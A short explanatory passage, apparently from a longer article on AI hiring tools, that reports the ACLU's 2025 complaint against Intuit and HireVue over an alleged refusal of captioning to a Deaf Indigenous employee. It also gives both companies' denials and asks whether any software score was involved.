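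The most recent prominent complaint concerns an Indigenous and Deaf woman employed by the software company Intuit. The American Civil Liberties Union and other organisations filed it against Intuit and HireVue in March 2025, with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The woman had applied for a promotion and asked for human captioning in a HireVue interview. According to the complaint, Intuit refused the request, rejected her application, and sent her feedback advising her to practise active listening.

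Both companies denied the allegations. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue's chief executive said Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment in this interview. Filing a complaint does not establish that either company broke the law.

If HireVue is right, there was no score to explain with an attention curve, and the advice about listening must have come from somewhere else. But if the complaint is right, the harm may have begun with the missing captions, before any model processed her answers. Either way, the employee would first need to know whether software scored her and what Intuit did with any score.
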